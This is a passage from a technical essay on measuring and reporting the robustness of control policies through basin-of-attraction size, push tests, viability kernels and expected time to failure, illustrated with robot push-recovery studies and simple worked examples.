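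Nonlinear changes of coordinates still alter the result. Suppose the recorded displacements follow a standard normal distribution and the engineer records the load on the stiffening spring, u = x + x³, instead of x. The variance of u is 1 + 6 + 15 = 22, so its standard deviation is about 4.7. A's edge at u = 2 is then only 0.43 standard deviations away. B's nearest edge, in temperature, is still 0.67 away, so B now ranks above A.

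The result also depends on which policy produced the recorded states, so scaling each policy's basin by its own states can make identical basins appear different in size. Suppose two scooter policies both recover whenever |z| is below 0.2, but z has a standard deviation of 0.02 under one and 0.04 under the other. The threshold is then ten standard deviations away for the first and five for the second. These distances describe how far ordinary swaying is from causing a fall, which may be useful, but they can be badly misleading as a measure of basin size, especially in many dimensions. Doubling the spread of ten coordinates reduces the scaled volume by a factor of 1,024. If a policy holds the scooter perfectly still, its covariance matrix is zero and the scaled distance is undefined.

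Learning software often produces such scales as a by-product. In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) trained a humanoid's recovery policy on observations normalized by a running mean and variance from the policy's own simulated runs. This is a sensible way to prepare a network's inputs, but a basin measured in those units could not be compared with one measured in another policy's units. Pooling the states of all the policies being compared would give them a common scale, though adding another policy would then change every result.

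### Pushes of stated force and duration

A push test needs no state coordinates. The tester lets the system settle at its target, applies a push w of known force and duration, and observes whether the system recovers. With the push included, the closed-loop system is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

Let w be a push, described by its force and duration, and let Φ(w) be the state when the push ends. The system recovers if Φ(w) lies in the basin B. A change of coordinates g turns this state into g(Φ(w)) and the basin into g(B), so the outcome is the same. The change doesn't affect the push's force or duration.

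Liu pushed a simulated 35-kilogram humanoid for a tenth of a second, in eight directions, with 200 runs at each force.

| Force, in newtons | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 100% | 100% | 85% | 79% | 68% | 68% |

The average of these six figures is 83 per cent. It rises to 91 per cent if each force is weighted in inverse proportion to its size, which might suit a place where weak pushes are more common. Reporting the whole curve avoids the need to choose weights. Plotting the curve against the logarithm of force changes the horizontal positions of the points but not their heights. Each point is still an average over the direction and timing of the push.

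A report has to give a push's duration as well as its force, because total momentum matters most for short pushes and force matters most for long ones. For the scooter, a sudden shove that changes the tilt rate by more than 0.6 radians per second takes z past its limit of 0.2, and the rider falls. If the same shove is spread evenly over one second, the policy u = 2λ²z keeps z below 0.067, and the policy could withstand that force indefinitely.

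Comparing forces alone can make a test look easier than it is. Van Marum and colleagues trained their controller with pushes of 200 to 800 newtons lasting 0.02 seconds, then tested the physical robot with pushes of 79 to 214 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. The test forces were mostly smaller, but the strongest training push delivered only 16 newton-seconds of momentum, about as much as the weakest test push. The strongest test push delivered 107. Liu's training pushes also reached 200 newtons but lasted a single control step of 0.02 seconds, so even the weakest test push delivered more momentum than any training push.

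In sideways tests, van Marum and colleagues' first controller sometimes survived a strong push but not a weaker one. They retrained it with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, close to the test distribution, and the new controller passed every test. But each push had at most five trials, and testing stopped at the first fall to protect the robot. A controller with a 55 per cent chance of recovery would pass five trials in a row one time in twenty. The stopping rule also biases the measured recovery rate downwards. If the true chance of recovery is 80 per cent, the average share of successful trials is about 64 per cent.

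Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, struck a Digit robot 36 times with a 6.4-kilogram ram driven by compressed air, testing three controllers. They argue that testers should report the ram's momentum before contact, because its force depends on how long contact lasts, which depends on the controller. Their results also show why the hardest hit a controller survives is a poor summary of its robustness. One controller recovered from a hit at 3.214 metres per second and fell at 3.216. The manufacturer's controller fell at 3.89, recovered at 4.23 and fell again at 4.26. Weng and colleagues report that the controller they consider best withstood 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, but the manufacturer's controller withstood 27.1 in the hit at 4.23 metres per second. The hits came at different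 phases of the robot's step, which may explain some of the irregular outcomes.

The largest push survived also tends to rise with the number of attempts. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses this measure for a two-legged robot called Bolt, after more than 300 pushes with an instrumented stick. It reports the impulse J (force added up over time) as a percentage of body weight multiplied by seconds, which helps when comparing robots of different masses. The result is still a time, though, and a second is longer for a small body than for a large one. Dividing J/(mg) by √(L/g), where m is mass, g is gravity and L is leg length, gives a pure number:

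J / (m√(gL)).

The paper scales walking speeds by √(gL) but does not scale pushes correspondingly. If they were scaled, a push of 4 per cent of body weight for one second would be twice as severe for a robot with 25-centimetre legs as for a person with one-metre legs.

A recovery curve leaves much of the basin untested, because pushes to the torso reach only a small set of states. Each policy also reaches a different set, because it acts during the push. That difference is fair if resisting the push is part of the task.

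In the two-policy example, the largest sudden temperature kick from the target that A survives is four times the largest that B survives. For displacement kicks, B's limit is three times A's. These ratios have no units, and neither requires a conversion between metres and kelvin. The factor of three does depend on measuring displacement kicks by distance, and it becomes fifteen if they are measured by the spring's load. But B survives the larger displacement kick on any scale that increases with distance.

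### The share of recoverable states

Some starting states are hopeless for every policy, so a low recovery probability may say more about the environment than about the policy. One correction is to divide by the probability of the viability kernel K, the set of states from which at least one policy could avoid failure for ever:

share = μ(B) / μ(K).

If a successful run must reach the target without failing, and the policy can avoid failure once there, then B lies inside K and the share is at most 1. For the scooter, the two sets are the same except at their edges, because no policy can recover once |z| exceeds 0.2. Its recovery probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.995 across four distributions, but its share is 1 under all of them.

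If a policy is worse than the best possible one, its share still depends on the distribution, though often less strongly than its recovery probability does. After a memory reset, the scooter recovers only if |z| starts below 0.148. With tilts within ±0.2 radians, widening the range of tilt rates from ±0.6 to ±6 radians per second reduces its recovery probability from 0.60 to 0.07, but reduces its share only from 80 to 74 per cent.

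Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, show how to compute the kernel for simple models of running, in which a body bounces on a springy leg. They look at the runner once per step, at the highest point of its flight. The state s is the share of its energy that is potential rather than kinetic, and the action a is the angle at which the leg will land. The runner fails if its body hits the ground or it starts moving backwards. The computation has four steps:

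1. Simulate one step from every pair (s, a) on a grid of 800 by 800, and discard the pairs that fail at once.
2. List the states that still have at least one action left.
3. Discard every pair that leads to a state outside this list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops changing.

The remaining states form the kernel, and the remaining pairs are the choices a policy can make without eventually failing. A second version of the algorithm allows for imprecise control by also discarding any pair from which an error of up to η degrees in the leg angle could lead out of the set.

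Heim and Spröwitz used these sets to compare leg designs before choosing a policy. A jointed leg with a nonlinear effective stiffness had the same kernel as a leg with a linear spring, but 36 per cent more viable state-action pairs. No policy for the linear leg could guarantee survival once errors in the landing angle exceeded 10.75 degrees, whereas the limit for the jointed leg was 20 degrees. The kernel therefore shows what the best policy could achieve, but not how much precision that policy needs.

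The state variable s is itself a choice of coordinate. At a fixed total energy, forward speed is proportional to √(1 − s), so the states with s above one half make up 50 per cent of the range of s but 71 per cent of the range of speeds. A share computed as a ratio of volumes would change if the tester used speed instead of s without also converting the distribution.

The same issue arises in Heim and Spröwitz's second example, a simulated one-legged robot. Its state at the top of each hop has two coordinates, height and forward speed, and its actions are the landing angle and the thrust. Tuning the leg's stiffness raised the viable share of state-action space from 0.08 to 0.23, while the kernel hardly changed. They computed these shares after scaling height and speed by upper bounds chosen by rule of thumb. If a higher bound added only failing states, it would lower both shares but leave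 their ratio unchanged.

In general, computing a kernel requires a grid, which quickly becomes infeasible as dimensions are added. Heim and Spröwitz note that approximations for special classes of system reach six to ten dimensions. A substitute that takes less computation is the union of the basins of all known policies, which must lie inside the kernel. In the taller box of the two-policy example, with displacements up to 3 metres and temperature deviations up to 8 kelvin, A and B together recover from half of the states. A's share of the recoverable states is therefore at most two-thirds, and B's is at most one half.

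Dividing basin size by the size of the kernel doesn't change which of two policies ranks higher under a given distribution, because both are divided by the same number. It is more useful for comparing results across environments, since it shows how much each policy achieves relative to what is possible. However, the kernel can be too large a denominator. A robot at the bottom of a pit, for example, may avoid damage forever but be unable to climb out. The denominator should then include only states from which some policy can reach the target.

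### Baselines and ranges of distributions

Comparing a policy with a baseline under the same distribution also removes the effect of states from which neither recovers. Van Marum and colleagues used the manufacturer's controller as one of their baselines. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies by pushing a simulated walking robot with 50 to 300 newtons for a tenth of a second. It plotted the force and direction of each push and fitted a boundary between recoveries and falls for each policy. If one policy's boundary encloses another's, the ranking of the two doesn't depend on which directions are more common, as far as the fitted boundaries are accurate.

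A ratio to a baseline is hard to interpret without the underlying figures. Raising the success rate from 98 to 99 per cent increases the number of successes by about 1 per cent but halves the number of failures. If the baseline for the scooter is to leave the motor off, the baseline's basin is a line with no area, so the ratio is infinite for any working policy. A ratio can therefore be larger in one environment than in another just because the first environment has a worse baseline.

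Testing both policies from the same starting states makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one policy recovers from 920 of 1,000 starts and the other from 900. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. With shared starts, if the first policy alone recovers from 30 of them and the second alone from 10, the standard error is 0.6 points.

The starts on which two policies disagree also show how far the ranking depends on the distribution. Let p_A be the probability of a start from which only A recovers, and p_B the probability of one from which only B does. Now suppose that someone else weights the starts differently, with the largest weight at most k times the smallest. Even if all of B's advantages get the largest weight and all of A's get the smallest, A still leads as long as

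p_A / p_B > k.

In the taller box, p_A is 1/4 and p_B is 1/6, so a reweighting by a factor of more than 1.5 can reverse A's lead. Estimates of how common each disturbance is could easily change by that much. In the example with 30 and 10 starts, the factor would have to exceed 3, ignoring sampling error. If one basin contains the other, no reweighting can reverse the lead, but a sample can only disprove containment, not prove it.

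A tester can also name several plausible distributions in advance and report the range of results for each policy. The tester should also report the range of the difference between the policies, because one policy can do better under every distribution even when the two ranges overlap. For example, the scooter's ordinary motor and the motor with twice the power have overlapping ranges, although the stronger motor did better in both tests.

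### From recovery probability to time before failure

If a system faces repeated disturbances, a basin probability can become a time. Let β be the probability of recovering from one kick, and suppose that the system settles at its target before the next kick arrives. The probability of surviving n kicks is βⁿ, and the first failure comes on average at kick number 1/(1 − β). With an average interval τ between kicks, the expected time to failure is about

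τ / (1 − β).

The time a policy lasts is measured in seconds or days, whatever coordinates describe the state. It also shows differences that are hard to see in probabilities near 1, since a policy with β = 0.999 lasts ten times as long as one with β = 0.99.

*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) works out how rare the kicks must be. Each kick adds a random jump to the current state, so its outcome depends on how far the system has returned to the target. The paper compares the probability density of states after a kick from the current state with the density after a kick from the target, and integrates the absolute difference between the two. When this integral is below ε, the chance of surviving the next kick is within ε of β.

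The independence time is the time by which almost every kicked system that will ever return has come this close to the target, and will stay this close until the next kick. "Almost" means that those still on the way make up at most a share δ of all kicked systems. If the kicks are always further apart than this, then

P(still in the basin after n kicks) ≥ (β − δ − ε)ⁿ.

Schultz and colleagues tested the bound on a driven pendulum with β = 0.9874. The independence time was about 60 time units for ε = 0.1 and about 100 for ε = 0.01, and δ was negligible. For kicks 100 time units apart, the simple formula gives an average of 79 kicks before failure, or 7,900 time units, while the bound guarantees an average of at least 44 kicks. The bound is conservative. In their simulations, the actual survival rate per kick at that spacing was within about 0.01 of β.

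Kicks that come too close together can add up. In one simulation, no single kick applied at the target state could push the pendulum out of its basin, but kicks every 0.1 time units soon did. Basin size can't predict such failures. Krakovská and colleagues describe two model fish populations that both settle at 100 kilotonnes and recover from any level above 20. They have identical basins and return from small deviations at the same rate. But one population survives the removal of 24 kilotonnes every six months and the other doesn't, because it regrows more slowly at intermediate levels.

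A nonlinear change of coordinates preserves expected escape times under continuous noise if one converts the noise along with the state, because relabelling states doesn't change the moment at which a trajectory leaves the basin. In Krakovská and colleagues' formula, an increasing change of coordinate g divides the probability density by g′ and multiplies the noise strength by g′² and the integration step by g′, and these factors cancel. They also state that nonlinear changes of coordinates do not in general preserve expected escape times, but that is true only if one doesn't convert the noise.

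Experiments with repeated pushes can estimate survival directly. *On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning* (2021) subjects a simulated humanoid to random pushes for up to 60 seconds, with about 20 pushes in a full episode. If the pushes were independent, a robot that recovered from 95 per cent of them would last the full minute 36 per cent of the time. But the pushes are three seconds apart on average, and the robot may not have settled before the next one, so the repeated-push test is more informative than this calculation.

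In the two-policy example, each policy's time to failure depends on how many of the kicks change displacement and how many change temperature. Suppose one kick arrives per day and the system settles before the next. Some kicks change only the displacement, by an amount drawn uniformly within ±3 metres, and the rest change only the temperature, uniformly within ±8 kelvin. Policy A survives a third of the displacement kicks and all the temperature kicks. Policy B survives all the displacement kicks and a quarter of the temperature kicks.

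| Share of kicks that are displacements | Expected time to failure, A | Expected time to failure, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| 50% | 3.0 days | 2.7 days |
| 90% | 1.7 days | 13 days |

Policies A and B last equally long when 53 per cent of the kicks are displacements. An engineer who knows the mix of kicks can choose between them without worrying about coordinates. If the mix is unknown, even precise measurements of both basins can't show which policy is more robust. Using a shared distribution removes disagreements about arithmetic and coordinates, but the resulting ranking holds only for the disturbances that the distribution describes.

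### Matching the question between environments

Two environments have no states in common, so they can't share a distribution over states. Even the same pushes can be easier to recover from in one environment than in another. Liu's policy, trained only on an open floor, recovered from 68 per cent of 300-newton pushes there and from all of them in a room with walls close by. Both figures are for the same policy, so the difference reflects how much the surroundings help. Liu attributes it to the policy's ability to brace against the walls.

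Comparing basin sizes between environments requires a measure that means the same thing in both. Suppose a scooter meets a pothole every ten minutes and recovers from 99.5 per cent of them, while a trolley brakes once a day and stops in time 90 per cent of the time. The scooter is more reliable per disturbance, but its expected time to failure is 33 hours of riding, while the trolley's is ten days. Both comparisons are correct, but a buyer who cares about accidents per day needs the expected time to failure. Someone who wants to know which policy was better designed might instead compare shares of recoverable states, using each environment's usual disturbances as its distribution.

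The definition of success must also be the same. Liu required the humanoid to stay within 45 degrees of upright and return to stable standing within ten seconds, while Van Marum and colleagues required only that the robot not fall. Volumes also depend on the number of dimensions, n, and taking the n-th root removes only part of that dependence.

### What a report of basin size should state

A reader who wants to reproduce or reuse a basin size needs the following information:

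- The versions of the policy and the environment, the limits on the actions, and everything that the state includes. For a policy with memory, this covers what the memory contained at the start of each run.
- The target, the tolerance around it, the time limit and the events that count as failure. Runs that had not settled by the time limit should have their own count.
- The distribution of starting states, with its coordinates, units and limits. Publishing the sampled states themselves lets others reweight the results.
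- For push tests, the force, duration, direction and point of contact of each push, and when it arrived. For impacts, the momentum and mass of the striking object.
- The number of runs, any rule for stopping early or choosing later starts from earlier results, and the standard error or a confidence interval.
- The recovery rate at each size of disturbance, along with any average and the weights behind it.
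- For comparisons between policies, results from shared starts, including how many starts only one of the policies recovered from.
- The range of results under other plausible distributions, and whether the ranking changed.
- For an expected time to failure, how often disturbances occur and how long the system takes to settle after one.
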